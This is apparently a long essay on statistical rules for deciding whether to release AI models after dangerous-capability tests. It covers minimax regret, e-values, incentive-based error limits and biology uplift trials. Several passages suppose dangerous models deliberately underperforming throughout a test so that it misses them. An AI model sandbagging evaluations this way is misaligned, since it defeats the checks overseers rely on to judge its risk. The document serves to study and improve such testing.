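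### Manski's treatment example

When there are only two possible actions, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the loss from that mistake. Manski uses this to criticise the usual error rates in medical trials.

In his example, patients with a cancer that is usually fatal live one year on average with the existing treatment. A new treatment will give them either four months or five years. Researchers run a trial with the conventional error rates, which are a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better.

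The trial has a lower error rate for the less harmful mistake. Patients lose 2/3 of a year on average if the new treatment is wrongly adopted, and a 5% chance of that error gives a regret of 1/30 of a year. They lose 4 years if it is wrongly rejected, and a 20% chance of that error gives a regret of 4/5 of a year.

| Chance of adopting a worse treatment | Chance of rejecting a better treatment | Largest regret |
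|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4/5 of a year |
| 20% | 5% | 1/5 of a year |
| 23.4% | 3.9% | 0.16 of a year |

Swapping the two error rates reduces the largest regret from 4/5 of a year to 1/5. Manski says that other tests may do better still. If the trial's results are normally distributed, the best test for the same number of patients is the one in the last row, where both mistakes have the same regret.

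The same balancing works for a safety test with one safe and one dangerous state. If a miss is *L* times as bad as a false alarm, the largest regret is smallest when the false alarm rate is *L* times the miss rate. This gives a reason for the earlier policy of keeping the false alarm rate at three times the miss rate on both weak and strong tests, which minimises the largest regret for a developer who considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, however common dangerous models are.

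Manski also reports a comparison for trials in which each patient either recovers or doesn't. With 145 patients on each treatment, always choosing the treatment that did better in the trial has a maximum regret of about 1 percentage point in the recovery rate. Requiring a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level has a maximum regret of about 5 points. This rule's regret is highest when the new treatment is better by about 8 points, because the trial then has a 60% chance of failing to show a significant improvement.

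Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, says the conventional error rates persist because doctors have limited training in statistics, consulting statisticians enforce convention, and funders, journals and regulators apply pressure. AI testing is new enough that it can still avoid adopting these error rates.

#### When the worst case is implausible

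Minimax regret does not depend on how likely the worst state is. If only one model in a million is catastrophic, B's expected harm is about twice A's, but the rule still selects B. If we include the earlier fourth state, in which a miss does 10¹² units of harm and B misses half of the models, B's largest regret is 500 billion units. The rule would then select withholding every model, which has a largest regret of *F*, even if the fourth state were almost impossible.

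In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this approach in economics, Opocher (2026) acknowledges that the worst cases in its proofs are often implausible. One remedy he suggests is to recalculate the worst case after the data arrive, using only the states the data have not ruled out. This would help little after a clean run, because any model with a capability rate below 100% could have produced one.

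Like a limit on the miss rate, the guarantee applies to the procedure and not to any one result, as Opocher also stresses.

### Giving misses extra weight

The economist Aleksey Tetenov proposed an asymmetric version of minimax regret in 2012. Applied to safety tests, it selects the procedure with the smallest value of

max (*K* × largest regret from a miss, largest regret from a false alarm).

The weight *K* expresses how much worse it is to cause harm by releasing a model than to lose an equal amount of benefit by withholding one. In the running example, the rule selects B whenever *K* is at least 1 and *F* is at most 10 units. Raising *K* widens the gap between B and the others.

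The rule is more informative when used in reverse, to find the weight *K* implied by an existing error limit. Suppose danger lies on a continuous scale with a threshold, and the harm from releasing a model above the threshold and the benefit lost by withholding one below it are each proportional to the model's distance from the threshold. Suppose also that the test measures a model's position with a normally distributed error. A 5% limit on misses then minimises the largest weighted regret if *K* is about 102, and a 1% limit does so if *K* is about 970.

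If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is safe, a 5% limit applies to false alarms, and the implied weights are reversed. A tester who follows the 5% convention with this null hypothesis in effect treats a unit of lost benefit as about 102 times as bad as a unit of harm, which few people would defend for a catastrophic capability.

The weakness of asymmetric regret is that doubling *K* has the same effect as doubling the harm estimate, so a developer could offset a strict *K* by choosing a low estimate of the harm. Stating the two numbers separately at least lets a regulator set *K* as a matter of policy and dispute the harm estimate on factual grounds.

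### A cap on the worst case

In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise that uses a prior without relying on it completely. Their restricted Bayes rule minimises the expected loss under the prior, but only among procedures whose worst-case loss is below a cap:

minimise Σ π(θ) R(θ, *d*), subject to max R(θ, *d*) ≤ cap.

The rule needs a prior, the size of each loss and a cap. Suppose again that *F* is at most 10 units. With a cap of 10 units, only B qualifies, so the rule selects B whatever the prior. With a cap of 100 units, A and B both qualify, and the rule selects A if the developer thinks that one model in a million is catastrophic, or B if it's one in a hundred.

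C fails both caps. Without a cap, the developer with the one-in-a-million prior would have chosen C. If 1% of models are in fact catastrophic, the cap of 100 reduces the expected harm from 6.0 units to 0.5. The developer still has the wrong prior and doesn't pick the best test.

The cap limits the miss rate in each state to the cap divided by the harm in that state. A cap of 10 allows a miss rate of up to 1% for catastrophic models and sets no limit for models of limited danger, but missing those models still adds to the expected harm the developer is trying to minimise.

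#### How much distrust a cap expresses

*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes the original setting, in which someone estimates an unknown quantity from a noisy measurement. Using the measurement as it stands has a worst-case risk of 1, the lowest possible. Hodges and Lehmann let the worst case rise to 1 + *t* so that the estimate could make some use of the prior. They showed that this is equivalent to minimising the expected loss under the worst prior of the form

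(1 − ε)π + ε*H*,

where π is the original prior and *H* can be any distribution. In other words, the decision maker trusts the prior except for a probability ε that it is worthless, and assumes the worst in that case.

For the developer with the one-in-a-million prior, the worst *H* makes every model catastrophic. C is then the best of the three procedures only if ε is below about 1 in 180,000, so very little distrust is enough to rule it out. A is best if ε is between about 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 11,000, and B is best if ε is higher.

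A cap is exactly equivalent to a value of ε only if the developer can choose procedures at random. With a cap of 100, for example, it could use C on a randomly chosen one in 11 models and A on the rest. The average loss for a catastrophic model would then be exactly 100, and the expected harm under the developer's prior would be slightly lower than with A alone. A regulator would have good reason to forbid this, because it would know which models had received the worse test.

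Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want to use results from earlier trials without raising the error rate too far. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) adapts Hodges and Lehmann's theorem to a cap on the Type I error rate. The best rule is an ordinary Bayesian one whose prior gives extra weight to the boundary of the null hypothesis. In a test for a dangerous capability, this would mean giving extra weight to the possibility that the model is exactly at the dangerous rate *p*₀, where a dangerous model is hardest to catch. Testers could then use results from earlier models while still limiting the miss rate if the new model differs from them.

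#### Partial priors

Manski mentions another hybrid, which chooses the procedure with the smallest expected loss under the worst prior in a range. For the earlier range, in which between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 models are catastrophic, it chooses B. If the upper end of the range were 1 in 100,000, it would choose A.

A range and a cap both require a judgement about how wrong the prior could be. The cap has an advantage in negotiations because a regulator can set it without discussing the prior. But it is no easier to justify than the customary 5%, and like any worst-case limit, it depends on which states are considered.

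### Stakes that change after the test

All of these rules assume that the developer knows the stakes before testing begins, but often it doesn't. For example, a developer might plan to give a model to a few vetted customers, see unusually reassuring test results, and decide to publish the weights instead.

*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) studies this problem using the example of a vaccine trial. Health officials plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the trial succeeds, but the evidence is so strong, and the virus so contagious, that they consider vaccinating everyone over 40. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee covers the original plan, but officials can't use it to judge whether the more drastic one is justified.

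Grünwald shows with an example why the p-value, which is the probability of evidence at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true, doesn't work for this. In a version of the example about release decisions, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it to vetted customers does 20 units of harm, opening it to the public does 100 and publishing the weights does 500. The developer wants an expected loss of at most 1 unit if the model is dangerous, so it chooses the widest release for which the p-value times the harm is at most 1. It releases the model to vetted customers if the p-value is 5% or less, opens it to the public at 1% or less, and publishes the weights at 0.2% or less.

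When the model is dangerous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected loss is therefore

4% × 20 + 0.8% × 100 + 0.2% × 500 = 2.6 units,

which is 2.6 times the limit. In another of Grünwald's examples, where the results influence which options are on the table, it is 3 times the limit. With more options, it can grow without bound.

#### E-values

Grünwald's solution is to replace the p-value with an e-value. An e-value is a number *S*, calculated from the test results, that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

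E[*S*] ≤ 1, for every dangerous state.

A large e-value is evidence that the model is not dangerous. An e-value is like the payout from a one-unit bet that the model is not dangerous, at odds that give the bettor no profit on average if the model is dangerous.

The developer fixes a limit ℓ on the expected loss before the test. After the test, it may take any action for which

harm if the model is dangerous ≤ *S* × ℓ.

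Whatever the result, the loss is at most *S* × ℓ, and *S* averages at most 1 for a dangerous model, so the expected loss is at most ℓ. This holds no matter who chose the options or whether they looked at the data first. The p-value rule fails because it replaces *S* with 1 divided by the p-value, which has an infinite average when the null hypothesis is true.

If a dangerous model succeeds on at least 1% of attempts and an acceptable model never succeeds, the e-value after n attempts without a success is 1/0.99ⁿ. A single success reduces it to zero. With ℓ at 1 unit, the developer could release the model to vetted customers after 299 clean attempts, release it to the public after 459, and publish the weights after 619. The developer can test for as long as it likes because the e-value is valid whenever testing stops. Wald's sequential test already used this idea, since its running score is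 the logarithm of an e-value.

A test that only passes or flags a model also provides an e-value for the hypothesis that the model is catastrophic. After a pass, the e-value is 1 divided by the test's miss rate, and after a flag it is 0. A pass therefore gives an e-value of 20 for A, 1,000 for B and 1.67 for C. Releasing a model that would do 1,000 units of harm then requires an ℓ of at least 50 with A, 1 with B and 600 with C, so if ℓ is 10, only B can justify release. These thresholds are the worst-case losses in the first table, so when the stakes are fixed, the rule is equivalent to a cap on the worst-case loss.

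The difference appears when the stakes change. Suppose the model passes B and the developer then decides to release it more widely, which would raise the harm from a catastrophic model to 5,000 units. This is within the limit of 10,000 (1,000 × 10), so the developer can proceed and keep the guarantee. A release that could do 20,000 units of harm would exceed that limit.

Grünwald suggests setting ℓ equal to the loss from doing nothing when one should have acted. For a release decision, that is *F*, the loss from withholding a safe model. If *F* is 20 units, B qualifies and A doesn't.

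#### What e-values cost

This flexibility weakens the evidence that a given amount of data provides. In one standard problem, Grünwald's 95% intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as the usual ones, and narrowing them to the usual width would take about twice as much data. He says that stopping tests early can often recover the difference. Statisticians also haven't yet worked out good e-values for many common problems.

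The guarantee does not mean that only 1% of models with an e-value of 100 are dangerous. Grünwald points out that such a claim would need a prior that people can fully trust.

The guarantee also requires the average e-value for dangerous models to be at most 1. After 1,000 clean attempts, the formula above gives an e-value of about 23,000. If 2% of dangerous models underperform throughout the test, the average is more than 460, and the guarantee fails. A valid e-value would have to allow for underperformance and could never exceed 50, however long the clean run. With such an e-value and ℓ at 1 unit, the developer could never justify opening the model to the public on the basis of a clean run alone.

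#### Which e-values to use

Many e-values are valid for the same test, and some are poor. For example, the constant 1 is an e-value, but it doesn't depend on the data. Grünwald discards a rule only if another rule with the same guarantee is at least as good for practically every result and sometimes better. Few rules fail this requirement.

Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, compare average losses instead. A rule is inadmissible if another rule with the same guarantee never has a higher average loss from false alarms in the cases considered, and has a lower one in at least one of them. Whether a rule is admissible therefore depends on which cases are considered. If the stakes can depend on the data in any way, almost every e-value that averages exactly 1 for a dangerous model is admissible.

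The result is more useful if the comparison covers only fixed stakes. For yes-or-no decisions with continuous data, an admissible e-value must then also rise with the likelihood ratio in favour of safety and take only values that match one of the possible losses. With a single fixed loss, this is the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The protection against misses still holds if the stakes change, because the restriction affects only the comparison of false alarms.

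The likelihood ratio itself meets these conditions if the loss can be any positive amount. If testers report it, others can therefore use the result even with stakes that nobody considered before the test.

Chugg and colleagues proved their main results for one dangerous state, one safe state and two actions. They leave open how to extend these results to a range of dangerous capability rates and to several forms of release, both of which occur in actual release decisions.

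One way to combine the two criteria is to use a Bayesian rule with a limit on the average loss from misses. The resulting rule multiplies the harm of every miss by 1 + λ/π₀, where π₀ is the prior probability of danger and λ is large enough to meet the limit. The limit therefore has the same effect on decisions as a larger estimate of the harm.

### Limits that make bluffing unprofitable

None of these rules takes into account why a developer submits a model for testing. A company that knows its product is bad may still submit it, hoping it passes by chance. Tetenov's working paper *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) derives the error limit from this possibility.

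Suppose that submitting a product costs *C*, a product that passes earns *R*, and a bad product passes with probability α. A company that submits a bad product gains α*R* − *C* on average. It has no reason to bluff if

α ≤ *C*/*R*.

In Tetenov's model, companies don't submit harmful products if the chance of passing is no more than the cost of a trial divided by the value of approval. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the limit is 5%. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) explains that a testing rule in this model is minimax, meaning it achieves the best possible worst case for society, exactly when no harmful product's chance of passing exceeds this limit.

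In the running example, suppose a released model earns 50 times what it costs to submit, so the limit is 2%. The table gives the average gain from submitting a model the developer knows is dangerous.

| | Limited danger | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 1.5*C* | 1.5*C* |
| Procedure B | 4*C* | −0.95*C* |
| Procedure C | −0.5*C* | 29*C* |

A deters neither kind of bluff. B deters developers with catastrophic models, and C deters only those with models of limited danger.

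#### Learning from the decision to submit

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends a stricter limit of *C*/(4*R*) for drug trials. A company submits a drug only if it expects to at least break even, so submitted drugs must pass at least *C*/*R* of the time. If ineffective drugs pass at most *C*/(4*R*) of the time, they make up at most a quarter of the drugs that pass.

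This bounds the share of bad products among those that pass. An ordinary error limit can do that only with a prior, but the regulator doesn't need one here because the company reveals something about its beliefs by paying for the trial. The bound assumes that companies judge their chances correctly and care only about average profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the analysis to companies that care about risk, and suggests that the US drug regulator might loosen its limit for less lucrative drugs.

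Companies may also choose how much evidence to collect, as in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025). If the regulator holds α fixed, a larger trial makes a good product more likely to be approved, but not a product exactly at the limit. An honest company therefore has more reason than a bluffing one to pay for a larger trial.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, connect these incentives to e-values, which they call betting scores. A company that pays for a trial is already betting on its product, and they propose a contract that states the terms of the bet. If a regulator limits the profit from a product to *C* times its e-value, where *C* is the cost of submitting it, a bad product earns no more than that cost on average. A developer could then earn more from a model with stronger evidence of safety, perhaps by being allowed to serve more users,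 while submitting an unsafe model would still not be profitable on average.

#### When a miss could be catastrophic

The deterrence argument carries over to AI in one helpful respect, because it discourages developers from rerunning a test until a dangerous model passes. If each attempt costs *C* and α is at most *C*/*R*, no attempt makes money on average, however many times the developer repeats the test. A regulator would have to charge for every run, including any that the developer would rather not report.

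However, the cost of a test may be very small compared with the revenue from a model. The cost of training doesn't count, because the developer has already paid it when deciding whether to submit the model. If submission costs $1 million and release is worth $10 billion, α can be at most 1 in 10,000. If 2% of dangerous models underperform throughout the test, no test can bring α below 2%. The regulator would then have to raise the cost of submission to at least $200 million, for example by charging a fee.

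More basically, deterrence works only on a developer that knows its model is dangerous. A developer that mistakenly believes its model is safe will submit it under any of these limits, so the test alone has to catch the danger. For a capability that nobody has seen before, such mistakes seem at least as likely as deception.

The formula also leaves out harm, which makes sense if every bad product stays off the market. But a catastrophic model that is released does the same damage whatever the developer earned from it. A company that gives away a model's weights may expect almost no revenue, so *C*/*R* would be very large and the rule would allow any miss rate, even though nobody can reverse the release. The 25% target for drugs is also unsuitable, because its justification is that rejecting an effective drug usually does more harm than approving an ineffective one.

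A regulator could still use *C*/*R* as an upper limit on the miss rate and apply a stricter limit where the harm requires it. In the running example, capping the worst-case loss at 10 units requires a miss rate of at most 1% for catastrophic models, which only B meets. But B misses 10% of models of limited danger, so developers still have a reason to submit them. Raising the cost of submission from 2% to 10% of the revenue from release would remove that reason without changing the test.

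## The two criteria applied to biology uplift trials

In an uplift trial, people make the attempts, some with the help of an AI model and some without, whereas in most of the tests described so far the model makes them. The organisers assign volunteers to the two groups at random, so any difference too large to be chance is probably due to the model. They often report the result as performance with AI divided by performance without it, a ratio also called the uplift. An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference.

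Testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the volunteers do safe proxy tasks that require similar skills. In these trials, a model counts as dangerous if its true uplift reaches a level that worries the testers, and a miss means passing a dangerous model.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The organisers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials to request.

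The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

| | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
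| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Cell culture comes closest, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is a significant difference, but excluding dropouts weakens the randomisation. There were other signs that AI helped. The AI group completed cell culture about six days sooner on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

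Few people completed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, an analysis that was not in their original plan. The estimated uplift for a typical task is 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some uplift. The AI group completed the core sequence slightly less often, but the estimated uplift for that sequence is still 1.32 because the model also uses the results of tasks on which AI users did better.

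### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, an uplift of about 2.1-fold. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of a significant result. The actual rates were much lower. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, a 2.6-fold uplift, to reach significance at the 5% level.

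The table below assumes a true completion rate of 6.6% without AI and uses the trial's test, a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

| True uplift | Completion rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 29% |
| 3 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 26% | 94% |

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate a 36% chance of detection if AI doubled the odds of success (an uplift of about 1.9) and a 73% chance if it tripled them (an uplift of about 2.7). For the exact test, those chances are only about 24% and 59%. By either calculation, a regulator that flags a model only after a significant result would miss most models that double the odds of success.

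### What each criterion concludes

Under error control, the conclusion depends on which null hypothesis is chosen. If the null is "no uplift", the trial gives no reason to raise an alarm. Even a false alarm limit far above 5% would not change this, because the p-value for the core sequence was 0.759.

If the null hypothesis is "the model is dangerous", the testers can pass the model only if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is below the dangerous level. For the core sequence, this limit is about 2.2, assuming the error in the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed, so the trial rules out a tripling but not a doubling.

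Expected harm requires a probability for each possible uplift. An approximation is to fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the uplift is normally distributed, to the interval from the pooled analysis. Its median is

√(0.74 × 2.62) ≈ 1.39,

and the standard deviation of the logarithm is

ln(2.62 / 0.74) / 3.92 ≈ 0.32.

This gives a probability of about 85% for some uplift, which agrees with the 85.5% from the full model. It gives about 13% for at least a doubling and 0.9% for at least a tripling.

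If a doubling counts as dangerous, the odds of danger are about 1 to 6.6. The rule from the section on expected harm then favours release only if a miss is at most 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would set the ratio that low for a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, so on this definition both criteria count against treating the model as safe.

The two criteria can disagree if only a tripling is dangerous. Error control allows the testers to pass the model. The probability of danger is about 0.9%, or odds of about 1 to 114, so under the expected-harm criterion a developer who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would also release the model, but a regulator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad would not. The regulator's decision depends heavily on the 0.9% estimate, which comes from the tail of an approximate curve, and the trial had too few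 successes to check that tail.

The result also depends on the starting assumptions. Hong and colleagues used weak priors, but experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) had predicted that AI would raise completion rates from 12% to 27%, an uplift of 2.25. Suppose someone expected that ratio for a typical task and was 95% sure that the true value was within a factor of about 2.7 of it. After the trial, that person would put the chance of at least a doubling at about 21%, instead of 13%.

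### From a proxy task to a catastrophe

None of these probabilities is the probability of a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA assembly, and gave people separate tasks instead of one project. They warn against using the results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because models and their users have been improving.

A simple formula shows how much is missing. Let *b* be the expected harm from novices who try to make such a virus without AI. If the measured uplift *U* applies in full to their chance of success, a model adds

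*b* × (*U* − 1).

The average of the fitted distribution is about 1.47, so the model adds 0.47*b*. The trial's 95% interval for *U* spans a factor of 3.5, whereas two reasonable people could easily disagree about *b* by a factor of 1,000. A bigger trial would narrow the interval for *U* but would not reduce the uncertainty about *b*.

The uplift might not carry over to real attacks. If would-be attackers usually fail because they can't get the materials, help with cell culture makes little difference. The uplift could also accumulate across stages, since an uplift of 1.42 at each of five independent stages would multiply the chance of completing all five by almost 6. The core sequence showed no sign of such an effect, but with only nine successes in total, it would have been hard to detect.

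The choice of proxy can also change the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A regulator would probably raise an alarm after seeing only this study, but probably not after seeing only the laboratory trial.

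Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why good benchmark scores may not carry over to the laboratory. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and physical technique may be easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For DNA assembly, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The shortfall looks partly like an elicitation gap, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and a more skilled user might have got more help from the same models.

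### OpenAI's 2024 study and its correction

An earlier dispute shows how a statistical convention can hide an effect. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a written test of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Each participant completed five tasks, one for each stage in creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which ones involved GPT-4.

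Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and each set of participants, and used a Bonferroni correction. No difference was significant at the corrected level. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only test.

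The study had five measures, five tasks and two sets of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. Correcting a 5% significance level for all 50 lowers it to 0.1%, and correcting for the ten accuracy comparisons alone lowers it to 0.5%. If an uncorrected test with 25 people in each group would detect an effect 80% of the time, the same test would detect it about 46% of the time at the 0.5% level and about 27% of the time at the 0.1% level. Correcting for all 50 comparisons therefore raises the chance of missing the effect from 20% to about 73%.

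Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that the Bonferroni correction was a mistake. He wrote that it is meant for researchers who try many hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds, but this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. The improvement in accuracy would have been statistically significant in a single test. He also pointed out that 25 people per group is a small sample and that a non-significant result can't prove the absence of an effect.

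Marcus is right about all of this, though some of his other evidence is weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compares to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, all five results would tend to favour it. He also notes that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score of concern on the formulation task, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about 17% of the time. His complaint that the study doesn't name its statistical test doesn't hold for the current page, because the appendix lists one-sided t-tests.

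OpenAI had largely agreed with the main criticism before he made it. Its report says that common statistical methods are designed to limit false positives, but that false negatives may be much more harmful in tests of model risk. OpenAI still described the uplift as "at most" mild, and reported only in a footnote that one reasonable analysis gave a statistically significant result.

The correction would matter much less under the expected-harm criterion, because the best estimate of the experts' gain is 0.88 points at any significance level. However, converting points into harm is difficult. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, but said that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

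### Uplift ratios as thresholds

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a smaller trial that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

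*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* reports trial ratios of 2.5 for Opus 4, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for the older Sonnet 3.7. Only the Opus 4 ratio was statistically significant. An earlier trial on the same kind of task, run for the release of Sonnet 3.7, gave a significant ratio of 2.1. With groups this small, two trials can easily produce ratios as far apart as 1.5 and 2.1, and a limit of 2 would fall between them.

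*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that regulators require a review when uplift exceeds a limit fixed in advance, and gives 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. Opus 4's ratio is half that. But a regulator who compares the estimate directly with the limit will often miss models whose true uplift is at or just above it. If a model's true uplift is exactly 5, random error will put the estimate below 5 about half the time, however many people take part in the trial.

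To keep the miss rate at 5%, the cutoff for the estimate must be lower. If *s* is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, the cutoff is

5 × exp(−1.645*s*).

For the core sequence in the laboratory trial, *s* is about 0.61, so a model would pass only if the measured uplift was below about 1.8. The trial measured 0.79, well below that cutoff. If the dangerous level were set at 2 instead, the cutoff would be about 0.73, and the same result would fail.

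A multiple also means different things for different tasks. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of people succeeded at cell culture without AI, so even a model that made everyone succeed would have had an uplift of only 1.8 and could never reach a limit of 5. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats a task that nobody can do without AI as having infinite uplift, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. But if only one person in a trial succeeds, and AI made no difference, there is about a 50% chance that this person was in the AI group, so an infinite ratio based on one success is weak evidence. Anthropic's ratios compare scores on written plans, so a ratio of 2.5 doesn't mean that people with Claude are 2.5 times as likely to obtain a weapon.

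*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. The company did so without waiting for a larger trial.

### More power and equivalence tests

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power, which means a 5% miss rate. The number of people a trial needs to reach that power depends mostly on the smallest uplift of concern. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, the standard approximation gives the following group sizes for a one-sided test.

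| Smallest uplift of concern | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.42 | 2,080 |
| 2 | 440 |
| 3 | 140 |
| 5 | 47 |

The laboratory trial had 76 or 77 people in each group, so it met this standard for a fivefold uplift. For a doubling, it would have needed 440 per group, almost six times as many. Each participant could attend up to 156 hours, so two groups of that size could spend about 137,000 hours in the laboratory. Besides costing more, a larger trial would teach more people about biological threats, which is partly why OpenAI kept its study small.

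Setting both error rates at 5% is also an odd choice if misses are worse than false alarms, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* holds. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the minimax regret rule sets the false alarm rate at three times the miss rate. In a trial the size of the laboratory one, a test for a doubling would then have a false alarm rate of about 40% and a miss rate of about 13%, compared with a miss rate of about 70% at the usual significance level. This needs no extra participants, but many harmless models would face further testing or added safeguards.

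Power also depends on guesses made before the trial. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power to detect an uplift of about 2.1, but had roughly a third of that power because so few people completed the tasks. An equivalence test doesn't have this weakness. It combines two one-sided tests, one of whether the data exclude effects above an upper limit and one of whether they exclude effects below a lower limit. Only the first matters for a release decision, because a model that makes novices worse at making viruses is not dangerous in this sense.

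That first test controls error with "the model is dangerous" as the null hypothesis. If too few people succeed, the interval is wide, the test can't exclude the upper limit, and the developer can't claim the model is safe. A small or badly planned trial therefore makes a safe model harder to clear without making a dangerous one easier to miss. This is a good reason to require the equivalence test even if nobody can afford a trial with 95% power. The developer and the regulator still have to agree on the upper limit before the trial.

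Clearing a harmless model at the lower limit would take a very large trial. If AI makes no difference and 6.6% of people succeed in both groups, testers would need about 640 people in each group to have a 95% chance of ruling out a doubling. A proxy task with a higher success rate would require fewer people, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of successes. At a success rate of 30%, testers would need about 105 people in each group, but an easier task could also be less like the work an attacker would have to do.

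## How AI developers and regulators decide when a test is inconclusive

When tests don't establish whether a model is dangerous, its developer still has to decide what to do with it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published rules for this situation, and the European Union has its own for companies that offer general-purpose models there. All describe dangerous capabilities in words, and none sets a maximum miss rate or a maximum expected harm. They differ mainly in what a developer should assume when the evidence is inconclusive.

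### OpenAI and "cannot rule out"

On 7 August, about four weeks before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments of the model, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities under our Preparedness Framework". The framework is OpenAI's set of rules for dangerous capabilities, and Critical is the level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

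Without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring its reasoning in every application where it acts as an agent. In statistical terms, the null hypothesis was that the model is dangerous, and OpenAI had to act on that hypothesis until the evidence was good enough to reject it.

But OpenAI did not state an error rate, so it is unclear what "rule out" means. After 299 clean attempts, a developer with a 5% limit on misses could say it had ruled out a capability rate of 1%, while one with a 1% limit would have to say it "cannot rule out" the capability. With a strict enough limit, a developer could say it "cannot rule out" the capability in any model.

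OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical, but treated Astra differently because of "strong enough performance that we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". If danger were the null hypothesis from the start, an untested model would also count as Critical. OpenAI instead seems to presume that a model is below the threshold until its results look alarming, and only then to presume the opposite. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms about weak models, but the chance of missing a dangerous model then depends on how strong a result has to be before the presumption changes, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

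#### Why a precaution can make sense at low odds

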